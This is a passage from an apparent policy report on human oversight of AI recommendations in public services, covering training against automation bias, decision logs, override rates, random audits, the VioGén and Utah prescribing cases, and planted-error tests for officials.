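Puppart and Aru cite two other short texts that worked. Chiang and Yin (2021) reduced over-reliance by warning people that an AI did worse on unfamiliar data, and a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel (2023) reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin's warning may have helped because it told people when to be careful. But this can't explain Morrill and Noetel's result if their text was as general as the Estonian one. Until someone works out why some texts work and others don't, "look for two equal payments from one employer" seems a safer warning than "the system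 makes mistakes", because it gives officials no reason to doubt refusals that don't involve such payments.

A longer course can change habits, at least for a while. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils used a language model in a science task. It recommends teaching practical habits as well as facts about AI, and measuring what people do as well as what they report. The Estonian results support this advice, because pupils who read the full text felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT wisely but then rejected nearly twice as many of its right answers.

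### Letting trainees experience a failure

Training changes people's behavior more when they experience a system's failures than when they are only told that it can fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults that set off no alarm, while the others were only told that this might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and overlooked fewer faults.

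However, the experience did not make them more careful with the system's diagnoses or less likely to follow wrong ones. Another experiment by Bahner's group, also with 24 people, tested an aid that recommended how to diagnose and manage faults. Trainees who had experienced rare failures checked more information before following its advice, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

These experiments are small and nearly 20 years old, and they used factory-style controls. Still, they suggest that people learn to watch for the kinds of failure they have already experienced. An official who has practised spotting doubled wages may be no better at finding a mistake in housing costs, or at noticing an urgent message that the system failed to mark.

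The office can train officials on a range of faults, then test them on one it left out. If officials catch the unfamiliar fault, they have probably learned a general habit, such as opening the document behind a figure. If they miss it, they have learned to spot only the faults they were shown, and the training needs to cover more.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

A trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how wrong advice affects people who have had a lot of training. The 44 physicians who took part had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, they each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors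 into three of the recommendations for a random half of the physicians.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the score covers all six cases and the errors lowered scores only in those three, the loss on those three was about 28 points.

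Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. It does show that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation. A similar course therefore wouldn't prove that an agency's officials catch errors.

In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians again judged six cases, three of them with flawed advice. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, so trained people can still benefit from help while deciding. The help has to come from an independent source, though, because a traffic light based on the duplicated wage record would have shown green for the cleaner's refusal.

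### Whether people learn from use alone

Officials may not learn which recommendations to distrust just by working with the system, so experience may not reduce their need for training. An article in The Parliament Magazine about the proposed AI Act described an experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

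The experiment appears to be one by Biermann, Horton and Walter. Their 2022 version, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, concluded that people could not verify the algorithm's quality. But according to Walter, the 2022 work also found that feedback on past decisions helped, which the article does not mention. *Advised by an Algorithm* (2025), by the same three researchers, again reports a benefit from feedback and adds a test in which the quality of the advice varied.

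In each of the main part's 16 rounds, 1,263 online participants guessed how many dots were in an image, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise their guess. The algorithm counted dots only near the edges, where there were fewer, so its estimates were too low. Some participants saw which areas it had counted, some learned the right number after each round, some got both and some got neither.

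The explanation made people follow the algorithm less but didn't make them more accurate. Feedback also made them follow it less, and their guesses improved. People who got both moved furthest from the algorithm's estimates but were no more accurate than people who got neither.

Walter explains the first result by saying that spotting bad advice and correcting it are separate skills. People who saw the algorithm ignore the centre of the image knew that its estimate was too low, but not the right number. The Estonian pupils had the same difficulty. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong answer 69 times, but then found the right one only 22 times. So exercises should have officials work out what the claimant should get after they spot an error.

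Feedback may help less in casework. Biermann and colleagues suggest that participants used the last correct number as a starting point for their next guess, which worked because the images were similar. An official can't estimate one claimant's wages from the previous claimant's. But officials could still learn from feedback how reliable the system and their own judgments are.

Officials get little feedback from live work, since one who wrongly accepts a refusal usually hears about it only if the claimant appeals. Walter considers feedback most promising where the algorithm, the task, the data and the person stay the same. Practice files are therefore better for giving feedback, because the office knows the right answers and can show them within minutes.

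There is also little field evidence on repeated use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier decisions affected later ones in their trial with one judge, and found no effect. They acknowledge that their test may have been too weak to detect one.

### Making people answer for their decisions

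Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who ran the 1999 cockpit experiment on automation bias, found in a study published in 2000 that people showed less of this bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In a related experiment, training about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission.

Paying people for accuracy has a similar but limited effect. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with an AI that was usually wrong. Payment raised the share of right answers among people using the AI from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right. The paid participants had a reason to try harder, but nobody had shown them how to recognise a wrong answer.

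If managers question officials only about their overrides, accepting the AI's recommendations becomes safer for officials. In the exercise, the colleague playing the manager therefore also asks about a recommendation the official accepted.

### Can training fix over-reliance?

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found the bias in both experts and novices. In a later experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when a simulated AI gave them a wrong suggestion.

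The conclusion still holds if "prevented" means "eliminated", because none of the training above came close to eliminating errors. But training can help an office without eliminating over-reliance. Experiencing failures reduced some errors in Bahner's experiments, and so did training about automation bias in Skitka's. It is reasonable to claim that training can reduce over-reliance when the system makes the kinds of error the training covers.

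Even that reduction may fade. Most of these experiments tested people soon after the training, so they can't show whether the reduction lasts six months. The office could schedule refreshers, but nobody yet knows how often they are needed, so it would have to measure how quickly the effect fades among its own officials and set the interval from that.

Training can also push officials into rejecting good advice, as the Estonian text seems to have done. This is a serious risk where 900 of 1,000 recommendations are right. Trainers can avoid it by including plenty of right recommendations in the exercises and deducting marks when officials override them. Biermann and colleagues found some evidence that people can tell good advice from bad. When the algorithm was accurate in every other round, participants who had both the explanation and feedback followed it more closely in the accurate rounds.

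Training does not give officials more time to check claims. An official can catch nine out of ten errors in training and still have time to check only 12 of the 30 claims she handles each day. She may choose those 12 better than before, but if her catch rate at work stays low, the office should look at her workload before sending her on another course.

### A programme for the benefits office

The numbers in this programme are illustrative, and an office would need to adjust them once it had results.

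| When | What officials do |
|---|---|
| Before their first live claim | Half a day on the software and its known faults, then two days of the four exercises |
| At the end of the course | A test on 40 new files |
| Every three months | Ten new files with feedback, and five decided without any recommendation |
| Before a system update goes live | Exercises on the faults of the new version, then a shorter test |

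In the test, the system's recommendation is wrong in 10 of the 40 files, and each of those files contains evidence of the mistake. At least one of the ten has a fault that the course did not cover. To pass, an official must override at least seven of the ten wrong recommendations and no more than one of the 30 right ones. She also has to reach the right outcome, since replacing one wrong amount with another doesn't help the claimant.

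Both limits are necessary, because an official who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. If all officials performed exactly at the pass mark in live work, they would miss 30 errors per 1,000 recommendations and introduce another 30, for a total of 60, compared with 80 now.

A test of this size will sometimes give the wrong result. An official whose true catch rate is 40% would still catch seven or more of the ten about once in 20 tests. One with a catch rate of 80% and a false override rate of 2% would pass both parts only about 77% of the time. Officials who fail should therefore get more practice and a second test with different files, and the office shouldn't discipline anyone over a single result.

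The test's 40 files take 24 minutes each, or 16 hours in total, which is nearly three days of claims work. A quarter of the recommendations are wrong, compared with a tenth in live work, so officials will probably be more alert than usual. Including the same ten errors at the live rate would take 100 files and 40 hours. The test can show whether officials are able to recognise errors, but measuring whether they do so in live work would require planting errors there.

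The quarterly files without a recommendation follow the EDPS checklist, which includes periodically testing how people decide without the system. If an official does worse on these files each time, she may be losing the skill she needs to check the system. If she does well on them but accepts wrong recommendations on other files, she still has the skill and isn't using it.

The EDPS also warns that a change in a system's logic can make earlier training obsolete. Suppose an update stops the system from counting wages twice but makes it misread income from self-employment. Officials who remember the old fault would keep looking for duplicates and might distrust refusals that are now correct. Before the update goes live, the office should run its practice files through the new version, drop exercises on faults the update fixed and write new ones for any it introduced.

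Seven officials are too few to show whether the programme works. A national agency could find out by choosing at random which offices train first and giving every office the same test three months later. The research also lacks a trial with serving officials, and this would provide one.

Managers need training as well, and the EDPS checklist includes refreshers on oversight for top management. In the benefits office, managers should decide ten of the practice files themselves, using the full evidence and timing their work, so that they know how long a proper check takes before they set a daily target. They should also practise two conversations with officials who read the file before deciding, one who overrode a correct recommendation and one who accepted a wrong one. Managers fail this exercise if they reprimand only the official who overrode.

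## What override rates and case records can show

To find out what officials do on a busy afternoon, outside a training test, the office needs records of their live decisions.

Agencies will find few ready-made methods for this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) based *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* on 87 papers and three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They divide monitoring into six kinds, one of which covers how people interact with a system. That kind took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature and raised a wider range of problems than the others. They say this could mean that it is relatively underexplored. They list these problems but don't test solutions.

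### What to record for each claim

Suppose the cleaner's payslip is in her file and Daniel accepts the refusal without opening it. A useful log would have these entries:

| Record | Entry for the cleaner's claim | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Refuse: income above limit", 97% confidence | What Daniel saw before he decided |
| System version | 4.1 | Whether a fault began or ended with an update |
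| Official | Daniel | Whether colleagues decide similar claims differently |
| Time spent | 50 seconds | Whether he had time to read the evidence |
| Files opened | None | Whether he could have seen the payslip |
| Decision | Refuse | Whether he followed the recommendation |
| Reason | "Wage record" | Which fact he relied on, and whether many overrides have the same cause |
| Later reversal | Paid on appeal after 11 weeks | That the refusal was wrong, or that new evidence arrived |

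Some log entries are more useful when reviewed together. Daniel gave the wage record as his reason but opened no files, so he probably relied on the system's summary of it. If he had opened the payslip, the log still could not have shown whether he read it.

The log should keep the output exactly as it appeared on the screen. Without such a record, nobody could have studied the faulty child welfare scores in Allegheny County.

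The EDPS checklist includes recording every override, but the benefits office also needs to record every acceptance, because the 60 errors its officials miss each week are all among the acceptances. The log also has to cover every program the officials use. If payslips are in a separate program, "none" under files opened may only mean that the log doesn't cover that program. Participants in the NIST workshops described similar trouble with logs scattered across different systems, according to Rao and colleagues.

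### The override rate and why a target fails

The override rate is easy to calculate from these records, and the EDPS suggests override frequency as a performance indicator. The rate alone is weak evidence of quality, since Offices A and B both had a rate of 5%. In Polish job centres where managers had forbidden overrides, a low rate would not even have shown that advisers agreed with the system.

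The override rate limits the share of errors that officials can catch. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officials override 6%, they catch at most 60% of the errors. If they override only 1%, they catch at most 10%. A very low override rate is therefore alarming when the office knows that its system makes many mistakes. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, officials who override 1% of recommendations could be catching every error or none.

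A manager who knows that 10% of recommendations are wrong might tell officials to override 10%. They now override 60 of 1,000, so they need another 40. If they can't find more errors and pick 40 of the accepted recommendations at random, they will correct two or three decisions and make about 37 correct ones wrong. They will meet the target, but the office's errors will rise from 80 to about 115, more than the 100 it would have made by accepting every recommendation.

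This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. Participants in the NIST workshops called it a major difficulty in monitoring AI.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk of further violence to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. According to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), officers answered 35 questions about each case, and the system added up weighted answers to give one of five risk levels. The level determined how much protection the police provided. Officers could raise it but not lower it, and they kept the system's level in 95% of cases.

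Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that officers were delegating their judgment to the system. The 95% is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. Officers who thought a level was too high had no way to override it, so they appear in the figure as agreeing. Officers also answered the questions themselves, so one who was worried about a woman could have marked more warning signs as present and raised the level without an override.

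Other facts would make the figure easier to interpret:

| Question | Reassuring answer | Alarming answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many levels were too low? | About 5%, mostly the ones officers raised | 20%, so officers corrected a quarter at most |
| What did officers do before keeping a level? | They looked for facts the form left out | They submitted the form and took the next case |
| What happened on busy shifts? | Officers raised levels as often as usual | They raised fewer |
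| Who raised levels? | Most officers, occasionally | A handful of officers, while the rest never did |
| What happened to women left at a low level? | Few suffered further violence | Many did, and their files contained warnings |

Eticas offers partial evidence on busy shifts, citing a 2020 source that reported officers relied more on the automatic result when the pandemic increased their workload. Eticas is inconsistent about who raised levels. It writes in one place that officers kept the level in 95% of cases and in another that 95% of officers did not change it. The second claim would be more worrying, because a woman's chance of a real review would depend on which officer she met.

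The judge Victoria Rosell suggested in The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) that VioGén could be more accurate if it used health and education records, which the form left out. An officer who learned about a hospital visit would have had a good reason to raise the risk level.

Outsiders cannot answer the remaining questions. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has rarely given academics access to the data. The ministry declined Eticas's offer of a free internal audit. It then dismissed the external audit because it relied on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations, according to a Spanish news report in the AI Incident Database. The ministry is right that 31 interviews can't measure how well officers correct the system, but it holds the records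 needed to measure this.

The 95% figure is also too old to describe what Spanish officers do now. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study. The share of active cases in the lowest risk category fell from 68% in 2015 to 45% in 2021, according to Eticas's own table, although Eticas calls the spread of risk levels stable. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) then introduced a new protocol, and the ministry's *Datos estadísticos* (2026) list four risk levels instead of five.

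### Better signals from ordinary records

An agency with a full log can look for signs of over-reliance before it knows which recommendations were wrong. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, so it gives the agency a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anyone decided badly.

One sign is that officials agree with uncertain recommendations as readily as with confident ones. In the benefits office, 30% of the 200 uncertain recommendations are wrong, compared with 5% of the other 800. Officials who noticed errors might override 36 of the uncertain recommendations (18%) and 24 of the others (3%). If they override 6% of each group, they are probably not telling strong recommendations from weak ones. But an official could produce the better pattern without opening a file, by overriding low-confidence recommendations at random. The comparison also misses errors in confident recommendations,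 such as the cleaner's refusal.

Officials with similar caseloads should have fairly similar override rates if the office allocates claims at random. Real differences take time to show. Each of the seven officials handles about 143 claims a week, so the weekly count for an official whose true override rate is 6% would normally vary by chance between 3 and 14. Over 13 weeks, that official's rate would normally be between 5% and 7%. If Daniel's rate for the quarter is 1%, somebody should read a few of his files.

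Even then, the comparison can't show who is right, and it misses any habit that everyone shares. If all seven officials ignore payslips, none will stand out. Override rates also wouldn't have identified the bail judges who improved on the algorithm.

Officials make some decisions too quickly to have read the file. One item on the EDPS checklist is whether an institution measures operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide these quick decisions. An official who spends 24 minutes on each of 12 claims and four minutes on each of the other 18 has the same average as one who spends 12 minutes on all 30. The office should count refusals that officials accept in less time than it takes to open and read the main document. Slow decisions are harder to interpret, because an official may leave a file open while she answers the phone.

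Reversals on appeal come closer to showing actual errors. Suppose 30 of the 60 errors officials let through each week are wrong refusals, and three of those claimants appeal and win. The office learns of those three errors but not the other 27, whose claimants may not know they can appeal or may have given up. It also won't learn of the 30 wrong payments, since people rarely appeal against money they should not have received. Reversals could fall because decisions have improved or because the appeal form has become harder to fill in. And if the cleaner first produces her payslip at the appeal, the reversal doesn't show that the official over-relied on the system.

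An update to the system can provide the clearest sign that officials are following its recommendations. Suppose version 4.1 recommends refusing claims with two equal wage entries, and version 4.2 recommends paying them. If officials accepted nearly all the refusals before the update and nearly all the payments after it, they were almost certainly following the system, because the evidence in the files had not changed. This test only works if the log records the version and nothing else changed at the same time, such as the income limit or the design of the screen. The office could rule out such changes as the cause by giving the new version to a random half of officials first.

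Participants in the NIST workshops also wanted baselines, with a review triggered when results move too far from them. The benefits office could decide in advance that a senior official will read 20 of the very fast refusals if their number doubles in a month. If the office waits until it has seen the numbers, officials will be tempted to explain the increase away.

### How a random audit measures the catch rate

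To calculate a catch rate, the office has to know which recommendations were wrong. It can estimate this with a random audit:

1. Pick claims at random from the whole caseload, whatever the system recommended and the official decided.
2. Ask an auditor to work out the right decision from the full evidence.
3. Set aside the claims in which the recommendation was wrong.
4. Count how many of those recommendations the official overrode.

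The required sample depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a margin of error *d* at 95% confidence, the number of wrong recommendations needed is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the catch rate. The office doesn't know *p* yet, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96.

Those are 96 wrong recommendations, and the auditor has to go through many right ones to find them. At 24 minutes a claim, the work grows quickly as the system improves:

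| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Claims to audit | Auditing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 384 hours |
| 5% | 1,920 | 768 hours |
| 1% | 9,600 | 3,840 hours |

The audit would take one official working full-time for three months if the error rate were 10%, but ten officials if it were 1%, which is more than the office employs. An estimate accurate to within five percentage points would require four times as many claims.

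If officials overrode 38 of the 96 wrong recommendations, the office's catch rate is probably between 30% and 50%. That range shows that officials accept most wrong recommendations, but it is too wide to show whether a new training course raised the catch rate by five points. The same audit measures the false override rate much more precisely, to within about one point, because it includes 864 right recommendations.

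The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example of a sampling rate. In the benefits office, that would mean 1,300 claims a quarter and a margin of error of about nine points. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, the same sample would contain about 13 errors, and the margin would be 27 points, too wide to be of much use. At the same rate, a national agency with a million decisions would have to audit 100,000 of them, far more than it needs. It makes more sense to set a target number of wrong recommendations and keep sampling until auditors have found that many.

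An audit also depends on the auditor being right. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that correct answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. For forecasts, such as whether a child will come to harm, auditors can only check whether the official considered the relevant evidence. This check is useful but does not give a catch rate.

### Sampling by risk and by group

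The office can save some work by auditing a larger share of uncertain recommendations, because they are wrong more often. A sample of 300 uncertain and 500 confident recommendations would contain about 90 errors in the first group and 25 in the second. If the catch rate is similar in both groups, these 800 audits would estimate it about as precisely as 960 chosen at random.

The office then has to weight the results by each group's share of all errors. Suppose officials overrode 48 of the 90 errors among uncertain recommendations and 5 of the 25 among confident ones. If uncertain recommendations account for 60% of all the office's errors, the estimated catch rate is 0.6 × 53% + 0.4 × 20%, or 40%. Adding the two groups together without weighting them would give 46%, which is too high.

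Auditing only the uncertain cases would cost even less, but it would miss the errors officials are worst at catching. An audit that left out cases rated low-risk would have the same problem. In 2021, fewer than 1% of VioGén's active cases were at the high or extreme level, so a random sample of 960 would have included about eight of them. The police could review every high and extreme case, but they would also need a large random sample from the lowest levels to find women whose risk had been rated too low.

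Averages can also hide a group that officials serve badly. If self-employed people make up 5% of claimants and the system is wrong about them as often as about anyone else, a random audit of 960 claims would contain about five wrong recommendations for them, too few to show how often officials catch such errors. Estimating that rate separately for four groups, each to within 10 percentage points, would take 3,840 audits. A small office can't do that many, but it could study one group each quarter, starting with people whose circumstances the system handles badly. Offices that use the same system could also pool their audits, although the combined result might hide one bad office.

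The EDPS wants samples to include both positive and negative outcomes, and the office should report the results for each separately. Suppose auditors agree with 99% of 900 payments and 60% of 100 refusals. Overall agreement is 95%, even though the auditors disagree with 40 of the 100 refusals.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has a sampling plan that becomes lighter over time. It comes from medicine, and after the first stage the AI acts without waiting for a physician, so it is only a partial model for AI-assisted decisions. The pilot, which covers an AI from the company Nolla Health that prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments, has three stages according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

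1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In a stage covering 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews them daily afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week until the pilot ends in October 2027.

Checking most closely at the start makes sense, when nobody knows how the system will behave with real patients. But the early stages include too few patients to show much about rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous prescriptions among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence.

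Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. This figure is as ambiguous as VioGén's 95%, because physicians who approve everything would also agree with the AI. If 4% of prescriptions are wrong, the first 100 patients will include about four errors. To measure how many of those the first physician caught, a second physician would have to find the errors independently, and four would be too few for a useful estimate.

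An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a more detailed plan. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The company must log every decision point and report how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its denials. It also compares the AI's outputs with clinicians' decisions case by case and grades incidents by their risk to patients, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A benefits office could grade its errors by severity in the same way, counting a wrong refusal that leaves someone without rent money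 separately from a £5 overpayment.

Practice may differ from the plan. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, but the draft requires a review of every case. The draft allows the state to approve changes in writing, so this could be an authorised amendment. Even so, if 4% of 1,000 renewals were wrong, reviewers checking 10% of them would see about four errors instead of 40.

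Both pilots move to lighter checks after a set number of patients. The Doctronic draft lists benchmarks, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but its safety protocol sets no pass mark for them. A government agency should also require good results before it moves to lighter checks, and should return to full checks after a major update or a bad audit. Otherwise it could relax its checks on schedule while officials were still missing most errors.

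### The burden on officials and their privacy

Software can record times and opened files with almost no extra work for officials. The audit takes one full-time person in an office where seven officials decide claims. Rao and colleagues report that some organisations avoid monitoring altogether because of its cost. An office that can't spare a full-time auditor could spread the audit's 960 claims over a year, which would take about a quarter of one official's time, and use the recorded times and opened files in the meantime. It would wait a year for an estimate, and any update during that year would make the result harder to interpret.

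The log also records how people work, including when Ruth took a break, how long she spent on each file and how her speed changed after she came back from sick leave. Removing her name would not protect her, because there are only seven officials and her manager could easily recognise her from her shifts. NIST workshop participants raised the general problem of reviewing system logs without invading people's privacy.

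Intrusive monitoring can also distort the data. Officials will read less if managers use the log to rank them by speed, and will leave files open while they do something else if managers punish fast decisions. In both cases, the recorded time stops showing how carefully officials checked. Officials who fear the log may also avoid overrides that could draw attention to them.

The office can reduce this risk by giving individual records to a small audit team and only team-level figures to line managers. Before it collects anything, it should tell officials what the log will contain, who can see it and when the office will delete it. Ruth should be able to see her own results and correct an entry that counts a 20-minute phone call as reading time. If the audit team finds a worrying pattern, it should first read the files with her, because the cause might be a broken link to the payslips.

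Claimants have an interest in the log too. The entry for the cleaner's claim shows that Daniel opened no files, which is the evidence she would need to argue that nobody had properly considered her case. An office that deleted its records before the deadline for appeals would protect Daniel's privacy but deprive her of that evidence. The office therefore needs to keep the log at least until the deadline passes, but the log doesn't need a second copy of her payslip, only a record that the document existed and that nobody opened it.

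## Testing officials with planted errors and blind cases

If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, auditors in the benefits office would need 3,840 hours to find the 96 errors needed for a reasonable estimate of the catch rate. The office could instead create 96 wrong recommendations, mix them in with officials' ordinary claims and count how many they override. Even if officials checked each one fully, this would take 38 hours, plus the time to build the files. Airports have tested their security staff in much the same way for over 20 years.

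### How airports test screeners

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of bags all day and hardly ever see a bomb. Threat Image Projection (TIP) software adds a fictional threat, a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb, to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that a message appears if she finds a fictional threat, misses one or raises an alarm over a bag without one. After finding a fictional threat, she has to inspect the bag again without it, since the passenger may have packed a real one.

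Britain's national aviation security programme includes threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images, for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by QinetiQ, the contractor that supplies the images. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who find too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The US also requires extra training after a low monthly score.

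*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that these scores predict how well screeners detect real threats. They compared the results of about 1.2 million fictional threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more fictional threats were also more likely to find the real items, with the odds of passing a covert test almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in the TIP score.

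However, the scores overstated the screeners' performance. They found 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the fictional ones. The data also contained no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who called every bag suspicious would have scored perfectly.

### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), the miss rate quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The main cause seems to be that people need stronger evidence before they report a target. Their ability to tell targets from other objects changes much less, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

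If the effect carries over to casework, officials will catch a smaller share of the system's errors as the system improves. These experiments used images, though, and reading a benefits file is a different task.

Planted targets can counteract the low-prevalence effect. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, 10% of which had a T. Adding 50 screens that all had a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts on the original screens, and false alarms stayed rare. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched each kind. Planting cases with doubled wages might therefore do little to help officials catch mistakes in housing costs.

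In harder tasks, planted targets can also cause false alarms. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 people who sorted images of blood cells, 20% of them cancerous. A third of the images had known answers and came with feedback. When 50% of the known cells were cancerous instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images but raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found the same in simulated breast screening, and no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling which images showed tumours.

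Planting errors could lead to more wrong decisions in an office whose system is already accurate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and officials catch four of them but wrongly override 1% of the correct ones. About 16 final decisions will be wrong. If planted errors raised the catch rate from 40% to 60% but also the false override rate from 1% to 2%, about 24 would be wrong.

### Planting errors in a benefits office

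In its 2025 paper, the EDPS recommends TIP as a model for keeping people attentive when they oversee automated decisions. The EDPS checklist includes regular "anomaly injections", with records of how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided that the tests neither impair operators' work nor affect individuals. Neither M-25-21 nor the AI Act requires them. A benefits office could run them like this:

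1. **Build the files.** An auditor copies a closed claim with a known error, such as the cleaner's, and changes the names, dates and reference numbers. The doubled wages, the payslip and the recommendation to refuse stay in. A second auditor confirms the right answer. For each such file, the auditors build another that looks similar but has a right recommendation.
2. **Choose how often to insert them.** Airports add threats to 1–4% of bags. At 2%, the office would insert 20 files a week, ten of them with a wrong recommendation, and each official would get about three. Full checks on all 20 would take eight hours.
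3. **Keep them away from real people.** Each file carries a marker that the official cannot see. The software blocks its payment and letter, and also any message to an employer or a fraud team. It leaves the file out of official statistics and the system's training data. Every evening, someone confirms that all the planted files have come back, and holds that day's letters if one is missing.
4. **Score the result.** The office records whether the official opened the payslip, whether she overrode the recommendation and whether she reached the right outcome. The files with right recommendations give a false override rate.
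5. **Give feedback.** As soon as she decides, the official learns that the file was a test and sees the payslip beside the wage record.

Airports test screeners by inserting images of threats into X-rays of real passengers' bags. The equivalent test for officials would replace a correct recommendation on a live claim with a wrong one, but a software fault could then cost the claimant money. Planting the errors in copies of closed claims avoids this risk.

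The choice of planted errors affects the catch rate. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. An office could therefore raise its catch rate just by planting easier errors, so it should keep the mix of difficulty constant when comparing quarters.

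The experts also did not always act on their doubts. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and only 10% of the correct ratings, but they revised ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). An office that asked officials how far they trusted each recommendation, without recording what they then decided, could overestimate how well they correct the AI's errors.

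Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even without feedback, but helped more with it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback after every item made people more reluctant to report rare targets, because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. The office should therefore give officials feedback on planted files, but avoid repeatedly telling them they were correct on ordinary claims.

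### Blind review

Auditors can only plant the kinds of error they already know about. A blind review can reveal other kinds, because a second official decides a real claim without seeing the system's recommendation or the first official's decision. If she would pay a claim that both the system and her colleague refused, the office may have found a fault the auditors didn't know to test for.

In a blind test, the choice of claims matters as much as what is hidden from the official. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the main US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary reviews, which also cover unflagged cases, raised that to 25. When the AI flagged every error it could detect, a gap remained, with 21 jurisdictions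 reaching the target on flagged cases alone and 27 with ordinary reviews added, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. An office that reviewed only the claims its system marked as doubtful would also miss errors the system could not detect.

A blind reviewer makes mistakes too. If she gets 2% of claims wrong and the system gets 1% wrong, they will disagree on about 30 of every 1,000 claims, and she will be wrong on about 20 of those. Ideally, whoever settles these disagreements should not know which answer came from the system.

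### Withholding recommendations at random

The office can measure how the system affects officials' decisions overall by hiding its recommendation on a random tenth of live claims and having officials decide them in the usual time. Claims with and without a visible recommendation should be alike on average, so a consistent difference between the decisions comes from the recommendations. Planted errors and blind review can't measure this overall effect.

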